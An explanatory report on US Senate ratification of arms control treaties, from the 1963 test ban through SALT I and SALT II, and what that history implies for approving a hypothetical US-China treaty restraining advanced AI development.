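# Senate ratification of US arms control treaties and what it implies for an AI agreement

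## How the Senate approves a treaty

In American law, a treaty is an international agreement that the president may ratify only with the Senate's approval. International lawyers use the word more broadly, for any binding agreement between states. Article II of the Constitution lets the president make treaties "by and with the Advice and Consent of the Senate", provided that two-thirds of the senators present concur. If all 100 senators vote, 34 can block a treaty. Since 1963, presidents have taken most of their nuclear arms control agreements with Moscow through this procedure, and that record is the nearest available guide to how a treaty restraining advanced AI would fare.

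This section describes what would have to happen in the Senate after a president signed an AI restraint treaty with China. In such a treaty, both governments would agree to limit, pause or ban the development of specified advanced AI systems.

A signature alone would not bind the United States. *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001), a study by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's research arm, quotes Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, who argued in 1902 that a signed text is "a mere project for a treaty" until the Senate consents. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, however, a government that has signed must not do anything that would defeat the agreement's purpose, until it makes clear that it will not join. The United States never ratified that convention, though the executive branch regards most of it as customary law.

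### From signature to committee

The president decides whether to call an agreement a treaty or use another legal form that doesn't need a two-thirds Senate vote. The president also decides when to send a treaty to the Senate, and occasionally never sends it. Senators can push back on the choice of legal form. In *Arthur J. Rynearson on the Senate in the Treaty-Making Process*, an interview about his years drafting treaty conditions for senators, Rynearson recalled a Foreign Relations chairman who threatened to stall diplomatic appointments unless the president submitted a particular agreement.

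The package the president sends to the Senate is usually long. New START, the 2010 treaty with Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, was about 20 pages and came with more than 300 pages of associated documents, according to *New START to the Floor!* (2010), a guide to the procedure from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group. An AI restraint treaty would probably also have a short main text and long annexes, which would define the covered systems and set the inspection rules.

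Senate rules send every treaty except reciprocal trade agreements to the Committee on Foreign Relations. Other committees have asked for particular treaties and never got them, but they hold hearings anyway, as Armed Services did on the 1963 test ban and several later treaties. For the INF and START treaties with Moscow, the Armed Services and Intelligence committees sent their findings to Foreign Relations, which included the recommendations in its report to the Senate. With an AI restraint treaty, Armed Services would presumably examine what the limits meant for the military, and Intelligence whether the United States could detect Chinese violations. Neither could block the treaty in committee, but an unfavorable report from either would help senators who wanted to vote no justify their vote.

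The chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee has more direct power, because the chairman ordinarily decides whether to hold hearings. The committee can report a treaty favorably, unfavorably or without recommendation, or it can do nothing, which is what usually happens when a treaty lacks the votes. The Senate has formally rejected very few treaties. The best-known defeat is the Treaty of Versailles, which won a majority of 49 to 35 on March 19, 1920 but fell seven votes short of the required two-thirds.

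Unlike a bill, which lapses when the two-year Congress ends and must be introduced again, a treaty stays before the Foreign Relations Committee until the Senate approves it or sends it back to the president. If the committee has reported a treaty but the Senate has not finished with it when a Congress ends, the committee must report it again. The Genocide Convention stayed on the committee's calendar from 1949 to 1986, and the committee reported it favorably five times before the Senate consented. A president who lacked the votes for an AI restraint treaty could likewise wait for the next election. Delay would probably do more harm than it did with the Genocide Convention, since a treaty that defined the restricted systems by today's technical thresholds could be out of date before the Senate reached it.

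### On the floor

Senators vote on a resolution of ratification, not on the treaty itself. The resolution gives the Senate's consent and lists any conditions on that consent. The Foreign Relations Committee proposes the first version. A resolution can be a single paragraph, but the one for the 2002 Moscow Treaty was longer than the treaty.

The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) describes the full procedure. The treaty waits one day on the Senate's calendar. The majority leader then moves to take it up, and opponents cannot filibuster that motion if the leader words it correctly. Senators first consider changes to the treaty's text. On a later day, they turn to the resolution of ratification and debate conditions before the final vote.

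The Senate usually skips most of these steps by unanimous consent. On October 21, 1998, it approved 30 uncontroversial treaties with a single vote in the closing minutes of a Congress. But a single senator can block unanimous consent by objecting. In December 2010, Senator Jim DeMint threatened to make the clerks read all 356 pages of New START and its supporting documents aloud, then backed down. Opponents can also prolong debate. To limit it, the leader needs cloture, which takes 60 votes, three-fifths of the whole Senate. A treaty with 67 supporters has enough votes for cloture, so a filibuster threatens it mainly by using up time. In 1992, Senate leaders feared that a long debate on START I would run into adjournment, so they filed for cloture and won it 87 to 6, which capped further consideration at 30 hours.

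If the resolution passes, the treaty goes back to the White House, and the president decides whether to ratify it. News reports often say that the Senate has ratified a treaty when it has only consented to ratification. According to Rynearson, the Senate's action is necessary for ratification but not sufficient. To ratify the treaty, the president signs an instrument of ratification, which the United States exchanges with the other country. Each side checks that the other has agreed to the same thing, and the treaty takes effect as its terms provide.

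An AI restraint treaty might well also need an ordinary law to carry it out, which the House would have to pass as well as the Senate. Congress has to pass such a law when a treaty requires spending or new criminal penalties, and limits on what private American companies may build would be hard to enforce without one. The Senate can ask the president to hold back the instrument of ratification until that law exists.

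### Counting to two-thirds

Approving a treaty takes two-thirds of the senators voting, rounded up, which is 67 votes out of 100 or 65 out of 97. The ayes must therefore be at least double the noes, so a senator who is unwilling to vote for a treaty can still help it by being absent. For example, a treaty fails at 66 to 34, but if one of the 34 misses the vote, the same 66 ayes are enough, because two-thirds of 99 is 66.

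In theory, 34 votes could approve a treaty, because a quorum is 51 senators and approval requires two-thirds of those present. In the early 1950s the Senate approved consular conventions with Ireland and the United Kingdom with two senators in the chamber. The publicity was bad, and the Senate has since held roll calls on important treaties when most members can attend.

The pivotal senator is the 67th when all 100 are ranked from most to least favorable to the treaty. A president who satisfies that senator has enough votes. Where the 67th senator sits depends on how many seats the president's party holds. The table assumes that everyone votes, that the president's party is united behind the treaty, and that all its members favor the treaty more than anyone in the other party does.

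| Seats held by the president's party | Votes needed from the other party | The pivotal senator | Who can carry a simple majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 22 | 22nd most favorable of 55 opponents | The other party |
| 55 | 12 | 12th most favorable of 45 | The president's party |
| 60 | 7 | 7th most favorable of 40 | The president's party |

When all 100 senators vote, a president whose party holds 60 seats, a majority neither party often reaches, still needs seven votes from the opposition. Those might come from senators who already favor arms control. A president whose party holds 45 seats needs 22, or two-fifths of the opposition, which is hard to reach without some of its leaders. Each defection from the president's party adds one to the number needed. In December 2010 the Senate voted 66 to 32 to take up New START, with nine Republicans in favor. That procedural motion needed only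 a majority, but 66 votes was also the minimum for final approval with 98 senators voting.

The framers required a two-thirds vote because they wanted treaties to be hard to approve. The Congressional Research Service study of 2001 gives two purposes for the Senate's role: to protect the rights of the states and to check a president who might do something excessive or undesirable by treaty. The fraction was close to existing practice, since the Articles of Confederation required nine of the thirteen states to assent to a treaty. It also reflected a recent dispute. In 1786 seven northern states had voted, over southern protests, to let John Jay set aside the American claim to navigate the Mississippi in return for a commercial treaty with Spain. A two-thirds rule made it difficult for one region to bargain away what another needed. Today the main divisions are between parties more than regions,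 but the rule protects a large minority of either kind.

The framers also seem to have expected the Senate to advise during negotiations, which was practical for a body of 26 members. According to the U.S. Senate's history page *Treaties*, George Washington came to the chamber in August 1789 for advice and consent on a pending treaty and grew frustrated when the senators sent it to a committee. Presidents soon began negotiating treaties before consulting the Senate. The Senate has since regained a little of its advisory role, for instance by appointing an observer group to the strategic arms talks that began in 1985. But senators usually have little leverage over a treaty until the other country has signed it.

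### Conditions, and who has to accept them

They use that leverage by attaching conditions. Because the Senate may refuse consent for any reason, it may also state the terms on which it would consent, and it has done so since the Jay Treaty with Britain in 1795. These conditions are traditionally divided into the kinds below.

| Kind of condition | What it does | Must the other country agree? | Example |
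|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment | Changes the treaty's text | Yes | Two amendments to the Panama Canal neutrality treaty in 1978 |
| Reservation | Changes US obligations but not the text | Yes, in a two-country treaty | Keeping a right to use incendiary weapons where this would minimize civilian casualties |
| Understanding | States how the United States reads a term | No | Reading "armed conflict" to exclude riots, in a convention on nuclear terrorism |
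| Declaration | States the Senate's view on a related policy | No | Views on NATO's importance, attached when it admitted new members |
| Proviso or other condition | Sets a requirement at home, such as a report | No | A presidential certification before joining the Chemical Weapons Convention |

The labels on Senate conditions are less reliable than they appear in the table. A foreign government may decide that an "understanding" changes the bargain, and international law lets it judge a condition by its substance rather than its label. In 1979, while the Foreign Relations Committee was considering the SALT II treaty with the Soviet Union, the former Yale law dean Eugene Rostow told it that a reservation "has the same effect as a letter from my mother". Worried about the ambiguity, the committee sorted its proposed conditions into those that needed no formal communication to the Soviet Union,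 those that the United States would have to communicate but Moscow need not accept, and those that required explicit Soviet agreement. The secretary of state confirmed that all of them would bind the president equally. The Senate used the same scheme for the INF Treaty in 1988, and it would suit an agreement with Beijing well.

An amendment to the text is the most disruptive condition the Senate can attach, because the president has to reopen negotiations before ratifying, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reservations, Understandings, Declarations, and Other Conditions to Treaties* (2022) explains. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation wrote in 2010 that the Senate had never amended the text of an arms control treaty. In a treaty between only the United States and China, a reservation would have much the same legal effect as an amendment, since either amounts to a counteroffer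 that China could refuse. If more countries joined, each could accept the reservation or object to it, and a year's silence would count as acceptance. But if a treaty serves its purpose only when every party performs all of it, every party has to accept the reservation. A joint halt in AI development looks like that sort of treaty, because exempting one party would weaken the others' reason to comply.

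Conditions also pass by a simple majority rather than two-thirds, which can endanger a treaty. Fifty-one senators could attach a demand that they knew China would reject. The president could not remove it afterwards, because ratifying the treaty means accepting all of the Senate's conditions. If the president's party held 55 seats, it could vote such demands down but would still need 12 more votes to approve the treaty. With 45 seats, it would need opposition votes to do either.

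### What a president can offer a hesitant senator

A president who lacks the votes for a treaty can offer an undecided senator a change to its terms, an assurance about what they mean, or a side-payment. Each option burdens different people.

Changing a treaty's terms requires the other country's agreement. In June 1978 the Senate rejected a tax convention with the United Kingdom in a 49 to 32 vote. Four days later it added a reservation and approved the convention by 82 to 5. By then the Treasury had promised the sponsor of another reservation that it would negotiate a protocol to settle his point, and the protocol followed in 1979. Britain was a friendly government negotiating over tax, whereas a senator who wanted more inspections of Chinese data centers would need the agreement of China, which might refuse or might accept only in return for similar access to American ones.

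An assurance about what a treaty means is easier to provide than a change to the treaty. If a senator fears that the words "advanced AI system" would cover software the armed forces already use, the administration can testify that they do not, or the Senate can write an understanding to that effect. Such testimony now carries more weight because of a dispute in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration interpreted the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses more loosely than the Senate thought it had been told. In response, the Senate has since 1988 required presidents to keep to the shared understanding at the time of consent, including what officials told the Senate about the text. An assurance can also become a change to the treaty. In October 1977, President Carter and General Torrijos of Panama issued a joint statement to clarify American rights under the canal's neutrality treaty, and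 the Senate then wrote the statement into the treaty as its two amendments.

A side-payment is money, a program or a policy that a treaty does not require but that a president offers to win votes for it. For an AI restraint treaty, it might be a subsidy for chip factories or a larger budget for military AI that the treaty still allowed. It counts as a side-payment whether the promise appears in a budget request, a letter to a senator or a condition in the resolution of ratification. China would have no say in it, so an administration could agree on it with senators without reopening the treaty.

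A senator who votes for a treaty in exchange for a promised multiyear program may have trouble getting the promise kept. Once the resolution of ratification has gone to the White House, the Senate cannot withdraw its consent unless the president agrees, but the program usually depends on money that both houses must keep appropriating, often under a later president. The senator therefore has reason to want the promise in writing and some of the money before the vote.

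## The first bargains: the 1963 test ban and the 1972 SALT agreements

In 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, set terms for supporting a treaty on nuclear testing. In 1972 the secretary of defense did the same for the first limits on long-range missiles. Both times they asked for military programs that the agreement allowed, and the Senate approved the agreement by a wide margin.

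### The test ban and its four safeguards

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on August 5, 1963. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Underground tests remained legal, but according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Limited Test Ban Treaty*, they could not spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders.

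Leaving out underground tests made the treaty possible. Earlier talks had deadlocked because Washington wanted on-site inspections and Moscow resisted them. The narrower ban did not require them, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, and the negotiators finished in 12 days.

In late May 1963, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), 34 senators proposed a resolution urging a test ban treaty. But approval could take as many as 67 votes, and most of the other senators could not assess a treaty's military effects themselves, so they would look to the military for guidance. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018), a study of how presidents win votes for arms control, describes the backing of the Joint Chiefs of Staff as necessary for ratification, though not always sufficient.

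The Joint Chiefs saw risks in the test ban and made their support conditional on four safeguards. The United States would test vigorously underground, keep its weapons laboratories strong, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and improve its ability to detect other countries' tests. Time magazine reported that their chairman, General Maxwell Taylor, then testified for the treaty.

The demand for readiness came from recent experience. In 1958 the United States and the Soviet Union had both stopped testing after making separate statements, without a formal agreement. The Soviet Union resumed on September 1, 1961, after what J. William Fulbright, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, called long preparations. The United States needed two weeks to follow, and then only with an underground test. A senator who remembered this could well fear that American laboratories would decline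 under a treaty while Soviet ones prepared for its end.

Fulbright presented the safeguards to the Senate on September 11, in a debate reprinted in the CIA's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963). He said the administration had promised his committee all four and that a letter from President Kennedy confirmed the promises. Everett Dirksen, the Senate's Republican leader, had read the letter aloud that day. Vance Hartke, an Indiana Democrat, then said he would vote for the treaty. He had worried about secret concessions and that Moscow might break the agreement. He cited Kennedy's promises to keep testing underground and to stay ready to resume the tests the treaty banned.

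Fulbright also reassured senators by explaining how little the treaty restricted. It did not affect the use of nuclear weapons in war, and he quoted a Soviet statement that Moscow, too, remained free to test underground and enlarge its stockpile.

On September 24 the Senate approved the treaty by 80 to 19, with 83 percent of voting Democrats and 76 percent of voting Republicans in favor. Approval required 66 votes, so 15 senators would have had to switch sides to defeat it. Had the chiefs opposed the treaty, they might have moved that many, but we can't tell from the vote alone. Kreps and colleagues also call Senator Henry Jackson, a Washington Democrat who favored large defense budgets, a crucial endorser.

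The government kept its promise about underground testing. *Nuclear Powers Sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty* (Gerber, 2023) reports that such tests increased after the treaty, and the Union of Concerned Scientists (2013) counts hundreds over the following decades. American tests continued until a unilateral moratorium in 1992. They gave the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore steady work, and both laboratories are still open. The United States never acted on its readiness to resume atmospheric tests, because the Soviet Union did not resume them.

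Detection improved in October 1963, the month the treaty took effect, when the Air Force launched the first two Vela satellites, which could spot nuclear explosions in space. Work on them had begun years earlier, so this safeguard was partly a promise to do something the government was already doing.

### Two agreements, two routes through Congress

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in November 1969 and produced two agreements, which President Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed on May 26, 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defenses against long-range missiles, and the Interim Agreement limited the missiles themselves.

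| | ABM Treaty | Interim Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What it limited | Missile defenses, to two sites in each country | Launchers for long-range missiles on land and on submarines |
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years |
| How Congress approved it | Two-thirds of the Senate | Joint resolution of both houses, by simple majorities |
| Senate vote | 88 to 2 | 88 to 2 |
| House vote | None | 330 to 7, then 308 to 4 on the Senate's version |

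The State Department recommended this division in a letter of June 10, 1972. The Interim Agreement could take effect only if the ABM Treaty did, so thirty-four senators could have stopped both by defeating the treaty, even though the Interim Agreement's missile limits needed only a simple majority.

By January 1972, according to Kreps and colleagues, the White House was hearing that no more than 20 senators would oppose the outcome of the SALT talks. This makes it doubtful that the administration kept the Interim Agreement out of the treaty process because it expected strong resistance in the Senate, as Ladha argues in *Whither the Treaty*. The agreement's modest purpose may be the reason instead. The Aerospace Corporation (2021) describes it as a temporary measure to restrain missile numbers while the two governments negotiated a fuller agreement. An existing statute also allowed Congress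 to approve arms limits by ordinary law.

The Interim Agreement was difficult to defend because it left the Soviet Union with more launchers than the United States. According to the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, the United States had 1,054 on land and 656 on submarines, a total of 1,710. A Baltimore Sun editorial reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972) put the Soviet figure at 2,130. The administration replied that the United States led in bombers, overseas bases and missiles with multiple warheads, none of which the agreement limited.

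### Laird, Trident and the B-1

Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and the Joint Chiefs then made a late demand for new weapons. On June 6 Laird told reporters that he could not support the SALT agreements if Congress refused to fund the new Trident missile submarine and other offensive weapons, chiefly the B-1 long-range bomber.

Nixon wanted both weapons but disliked the linkage. That June, he discussed with William Rogers and Henry Kissinger what Rogers should tell the Senate, according to a transcript from the Office of the Historian, *Conversation Among President Nixon, Secretary of State Rogers, and the President's Assistant*. Nixon expected Laird's threat to start a fight with Fulbright and other critics of defense spending. Rogers worried that Jackson, on the other side, might propose delaying ratification until Congress had settled the defense budget. They agreed that Rogers would defend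 the agreements and the weapons on their separate merits.

Nixon also argued privately that the agreements conceded little, because Congress would not have funded a crash missile program anyway and had approved missile defenses by a single vote.

Backing the weapons was also a small concession for Nixon. He had requested extra money for Trident before the agreements existed, and Kissinger later wrote that these were steps the administration was "determined to do anyway". Kreps and colleagues conclude that Nixon, a Republican whom hawks trusted, did not have to concede much. Laird's linkage mainly gave supporters of the weapons a better argument in Congress, which still had to approve the money. The Congressional Record shows that the Senate was debating Trident on July 27, while the SALT agreements awaited approval.

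Another promise about funding had already affected the negotiations. The chiefs had recommended a missile defense site around Washington, and Laird had guaranteed in writing that Congress would approve it, so the American negotiators secured the right to build one. Kissinger told Nixon and Rogers that this had been a major mistake, because he believed the United States could otherwise have kept a planned site at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. Rogers doubted that Congress would fund the Washington site, and the United States never built it.

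### Jackson's amendment

Jackson wanted a rule for the next agreement. He did not accept that better American technology made up for a Soviet lead in launchers, least of all in a permanent treaty. According to the Sun editorial, he first proposed abandoning the Interim Agreement if the Soviet Union undertook a huge buildup. The administration then backed a milder amendment, which asked the president to seek equal levels of long-range forces in any future treaty. The Senate adopted it on September 14 by 56 to 35, as Voteview's *Key Vote 92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 824* records. The vote fell short of two-thirds, but the amendment needed only a simple majority.

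Jackson's amendment suited Nixon because it didn't change the signed agreement or require anything from Moscow. Rogers and Kissinger had opposed reservations, which could have reopened the talks. The amendment instead made the job harder for whoever negotiated the next agreement, which would need a two-thirds vote and would have to meet a standard Jackson had written. Nixon also let Jackson choose the chiefs' representative at the talks, Lieutenant General Edward Rowny, a privilege the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office calls unusual.

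The House accepted the Senate's version on September 25, and it became law on September 30. That same day Nixon and Kissinger discussed SALT and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency with Jackson. The administration soon began what Kreps and colleagues call a "purge" of the agency, partly to placate hawks, who thought the agency had conceded too much. *The Aftermath of SALT*, a hawkish article, accused the agency of a "free-and-easy attitude" toward American defenses.

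It is unclear how much of the turnover was a concession to Jackson, since the administration was itself inclined toward a purge. Rogers had predicted in June that Gerard Smith, the agency's director and chief SALT negotiator, would soon resign. Replacing officials did not increase the defense budget, but it removed people with negotiating experience shortly before a harder round of talks.

### Did the bargains permit restraint or redirect the arms race?

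The case for the safeguards rests mainly on 1963. The Joint Chiefs set conditions, got them and supported the treaty, and at least one doubtful senator cited the resulting promises when he announced his vote. Given its margin, the treaty might have passed without the safeguards, but Kennedy had little reason to take the risk. The treaty also ended atmospheric testing by the superpowers, which the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, calls a significant public health success.

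The same group argues that the treaty helped both countries develop new weapons by making underground tests routine. Similarly, Kreps and colleagues find that in later bargains, when a president seen as a dove limited one kind of weapon, increases elsewhere offset part of the cut.

The growth in underground testing cannot all be attributed to the safeguards. Underground tests stayed legal because the two sides could not agree on inspections, and without any treaty both countries would probably have kept testing underground as well as in the atmosphere. The first safeguard committed the United States to tests that the treaty merely allowed, which made it harder for later presidents to cut back. The safeguard accounts only for the tests they would otherwise have cut, and that number is hard to estimate.

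The largest gap in the 1972 agreements was the absence of limits on missiles carrying several warheads that could each strike a different target. *Special SALT BriefNotes May 1972* (1972), a set of American briefing notes, blames Moscow because the Soviet side wanted to restrict production and deployment but would not accept the inspections needed to verify this. Kreps and colleagues add that the administration did not pursue a ban partly because the chiefs would not have supported one. If so, the concessions made for their support went beyond Trident and the B-1 to include a narrower agreement, which left either country free to add warheads without adding launchers.

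Critics and defenders of the 1972 agreements also measured restraint differently. A critique published by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022) objects that defenders compared the permitted forces with those they expected in five years without an agreement, and ignored the levels at the start of the talks. The defenders' comparison was the right one for judging what the agreement changed, but it depended on a forecast of Soviet building because nobody could observe what would have happened without an agreement.

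An AI restraint treaty would achieve less if permitted activity could easily replace what it banned. Underground tests largely spared the public from fallout, but they let weapons designers continue their work. Suppose a treaty capped the computing power used to train AI systems, and a president won votes for it by funding research into more efficient training methods. Both governments could obey the cap while building the systems it was meant to delay. Funding to detect secret training runs, like the 1963 promise of better detection, would strengthen the treaty.

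## SALT II, 1979 to 1986: a treaty that never reached a vote

President Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed the second strategic arms limitation treaty, SALT II, in Vienna on June 18, 1979. Carter sent it to the Senate four days later. Three committees held hearings on it and one recommended approval, but the full Senate never voted. Both countries still broadly kept to its limits until 1986.

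The treaty was overdue by 1979, since President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev had settled its main numbers at Vladivostok in November 1974. According to the Aerospace Corporation, cruise missiles and the Soviet Backfire bomber were still in dispute when Carter took office in 1977. Carter wanted deeper cuts, and the Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the government's SALT II documents quotes him as "wiping the slate clean" of Henry Kissinger's proposals. Moscow rejected his alternative that March, and the negotiators eventually returned to something close to the Vladivostok numbers. The delay helped push the Senate debate into the months before a presidential election in which Howard Baker, the Senate's Republican leader, was a candidate.

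### What the treaty limited

SALT II gave both countries the same ceilings, as Jackson's 1972 amendment had called for. The treaty's text, in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, gives the overall limit. *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II)*, a summary by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), gives the limits within it.

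| Ceiling for each country | What counted toward it |
|---|---|
| 2,400, then 2,250 from January 1, 1981 | Launchers for long-range missiles on land and on submarines, heavy bombers, and ballistic missiles carried by aircraft |
| 1,320 | Multiple-warhead missiles, plus heavy bombers equipped for cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometers |
| 1,200 | Multiple-warhead missiles only |
| 820 | Multiple-warhead missiles based on land |

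The treaty limited each land-based missile to 10 warheads. It also froze launchers for the largest land-based missiles at 308, according to the Federation of American Scientists newsletter *SALT III Emerging Out of SALT II* (1979). Only the Soviet Union had such missiles. The treaty would expire at the end of 1985.

### The case against the treaty

Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense who had helped negotiate SALT I, was the most prominent critic outside the Senate. He belonged to the Committee on the Present Danger, a bipartisan group of former officials who warned that the Soviet Union was building up its forces to dominate. *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, sets out his reasoning.

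Nitze worried most about the Soviet SS-18 missile, which weighed more than 200 tons at launch, against about 78 for the American Minuteman III. A larger missile can carry a heavier payload, known as its throw-weight, and so more or bigger warheads. Nitze calculated that by the mid-1980s the Soviet Union could destroy 90 percent of America's land-based missiles with about a third of its own multiple-warhead missiles. The president would still have submarines and bombers. But if he used them against Soviet cities, Moscow would have enough missiles left to destroy American cities in return, so he might surrender instead. Nitze thought this unlikely in an actual war, but he believed that Soviet leaders who expected an American president to back down would take more risks everywhere else.

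SALT II limited launchers and warheads per missile but did not limit throw-weight. Nitze also argued that the equal ceiling of 820 launchers for land-based missiles with multiple warheads would be unequal in practice, because the United States could not field more than about 550 such missiles before the treaty expired.

Secretary of State Cyrus Vance replied that the cap of 10 warheads on each SS-18 was useful. Nitze answered that the Soviets probably wouldn't have loaded more before 1985. Defense Secretary Harold Brown attacked the scenario, doubting that any leader could distinguish between 70 million and 100 million deaths, or that anyone could estimate such numbers reliably. He told the Senate that the two countries' forces were essentially equivalent, so neither would gain by striking first. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, privately called Nitze's scenarios "highly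 implausible" but agreed that the Minuteman missiles would no longer be secure within five years.

Rejecting the treaty would not have removed any SS-18s, so the vulnerability of American missiles was a weak reason to vote against it. Nitze's stronger argument was that a modest treaty would reassure the public, and Congress would then spend less on defense. The administration expected the treaty to help win money for new American weapons, and Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, saw it as a bridge to a later treaty that would reduce heavy missiles. In 1979 the evidence favored the administration on spending, since Carter raised his defense budget to win votes for the treaty.

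Senators had trouble judging these claims for themselves. Nitze sent Frank Church, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, estimates of what would survive a Soviet attack, and said that two senior officers had found them consistent with secret war-planning studies. Members of Congress could not see the war plans, and they would be in a similar position with an AI restraint treaty if the main evidence about AI capabilities came from classified assessments or company tests.

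Critics also objected that the treaty did not count the Backfire as a heavy bomber, although they said it could reach the United States. Moscow gave separate assurances that it would not turn the Backfire into an intercontinental aircraft, but these did not satisfy them. According to *S.A.L.T. fight* (1979), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, Alexander Haig, who had just stepped down as NATO's commander, raised the bomber and the heavy missiles with Newsweek but stopped short of opposing the treaty.

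Verification depended on satellites and other means of observing from a distance. Early in 1979, the United States lost the listening posts in Iran that it used to follow Soviet missile tests, because of the Iranian revolution. The news report *Carter has uphill fight ahead over S.A.L.T. II* quoted Jackson in May calling the treaty "substantially unequal and unverifiable". The worry appears to have eased over the summer, a change that *SALT Verification Fears Begin to Ease in Senate* (Marsh, 1979) described by July 30. It returned in the autumn for a reason that had little to do with missile tests.

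Some senators objected that SALT II allowed too much. George McGovern, a South Dakota Democrat, said that by the time the treaty expired, both countries would have more than tripled the number of warheads they held before the SALT talks. He would vote for it only if it led to real reductions. On November 1 he won the Foreign Relations Committee's unanimous support for a declaration calling for yearly cuts in the next treaty. The declaration was not binding and required little of Carter.

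### What Carter offered for votes

Hawks did not trust Carter. He had spoken in his inaugural address of eliminating all nuclear weapons, and on June 30, 1977, he canceled the B-1 bomber, a decision Vance later called "politically costly". Kreps and colleagues argue that a president with this reputation has to offer more to win Senate approval than a president seen as a hawk would, a difference they call the ratification premium. In their account, the most useful thing such a president can secure is the endorsement of a hawkish defense specialist whom other senators trust.

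Carter approved the MX, a large new land-based missile, shortly before the June summit. The Pentagon did not yet know how to base it so that it would survive an attack. According to the FAS newsletter, Brown testified that Carter had told him not to worry, because someone would find a suitable scheme. The newsletter said that no major weapon had ever been "so tangibly encouraged by a SALT treaty". It also reported that arms control supporters generally thought the MX might have gone ahead without a treaty, and Carter had called the missile vital in 1977. So the treaty may have affected the timing of the decision more than its substance.

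The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported SALT II by the time the hearings opened, which an unnamed Pentagon official attributed to "a silent bargaining process" with the administration. But Carter still had no hawkish senator to vouch for the treaty. Jackson compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Lieutenant General Edward Rowny, whom Jackson had placed on the negotiating team, resigned on the eve of the signing. White House aides had hoped that Baker, who had helped them pass the Panama Canal treaties, would back SALT II in return for "a huge and well-publicized price", but he came out against it on June 27. The Press' *'No' to S.A.L.T* (1979) reported that he would work to defeat the treaty unless Carter and the Soviet Union agreed to change it.

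That left Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat known as a defense expert. According to a White House memo from January, Nunn might be one of the few senators who could counter Jackson. Lawton Chiles, a Florida Democrat, told a reporter that most senators had no time to master SALT, "so you look around for somebody you can trust".

Nunn had doubts about the treaty's terms, but he mainly wanted a larger defense budget. As the hearings began in July, he said he would support SALT II in return for substantial increases. Carter publicly resisted on July 27. On August 2 Nunn and two colleagues wrote to ask for growth of at least 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation; Carter had asked for 3 percent. After five years, a budget growing at 5 percent a year would be about a tenth larger than one growing at 3 percent. Carter conceded part of the increase in early October and on December 12 announced growth of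 around 4 percent. He later said that Nunn had used the treaty "in a legitimate fashion" to get promises of more spending.

The administration had argued publicly for doing both. In the spring of 1979, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, it said that without SALT II the country would still need all its planned defense increases, and many more. This made the increases easier to defend, but it gave senators little reason to think voting for the treaty would produce extra defense money.

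More military spending also risked losing the votes of doves. In March, McGovern, Mark Hatfield and William Proxmire had written to Carter asking him not to violate the spirit of the talks by building up weapons the treaty did not limit. If those three had voted no, Carter would have needed three more hawks to replace them.

There is little evidence that the promises changed any votes. Robert Byrd of West Virginia, the Democratic majority leader, endorsed the treaty after Carter assured him in writing that he would press ahead with new weapons, including cruise missiles. But supporters had long expected Byrd's backing, according to the 1979 press report *SALT Survives Tough Test, Picks Up Support of Byrd*. Nunn kept asking for more. On December 17, five days after Carter announced the 4 percent increase, Nunn and 18 other senators, including Chiles, sent the president a letter about America's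 declining military position. Carter's reply, *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty Letter to 19 Members of the Senate* (1979), thanked them for commending his five-year defense program and offered meetings about their remaining concerns. The senators had welcomed the money without committing to the treaty.

### From the Soviet brigade to Carter's letter

At the end of August it became public that American officials disagreed about whether a Soviet brigade in Cuba was a combat unit. The brigade had been there since the missile crisis of 1962. It had no bearing on the missile limits, but many senators saw its late discovery as an intelligence failure, which made them doubt that the United States could catch Soviet cheating. The dispute also damaged confidence in Carter and delayed the hearings.

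The Foreign Relations Committee began working through proposed conditions on October 15. The administration feared those that needed Soviet agreement, which were therefore called "killer" amendments. Eight of the 15 members reliably voted against them, and none passed. Opponents used the sessions to prepare for the floor debate. An aide to Jesse Helms, a North Carolina Republican, said the senator had 50 amendments ready. Richard Lugar of Indiana would not promise to support the treaty even if the committee adopted his amendment. The committee also let Rowny sit at the witness table as the minority's consultant.

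In early November, Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. The committee still approved SALT II that month, by 9 votes to 6. That sent the treaty to the floor, but it was one vote short of two-thirds of the committee. The crisis in Iran and a crowded calendar made a floor debate unlikely before the end of the year, according to The Washington Post's *Senate SALT Debate Not Seen Likely to Begin This Year* (1979). Carter now hoped for a debate early in 1980 and a vote in early spring.

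In December the Armed Services Committee adopted a report by Jackson that condemned the treaty. The vote was 10 to 0, with 7 abstentions, according to *The case for proceeding directly to SALT III*, a Christian Science Monitor article by an opponent of SALT II. A committee with a Democratic majority had found a Democratic president's treaty contrary to the national interest, which made it easier for doubtful Democrats to vote no. Nunn voted against releasing the report and was reportedly leaning toward approving the treaty.

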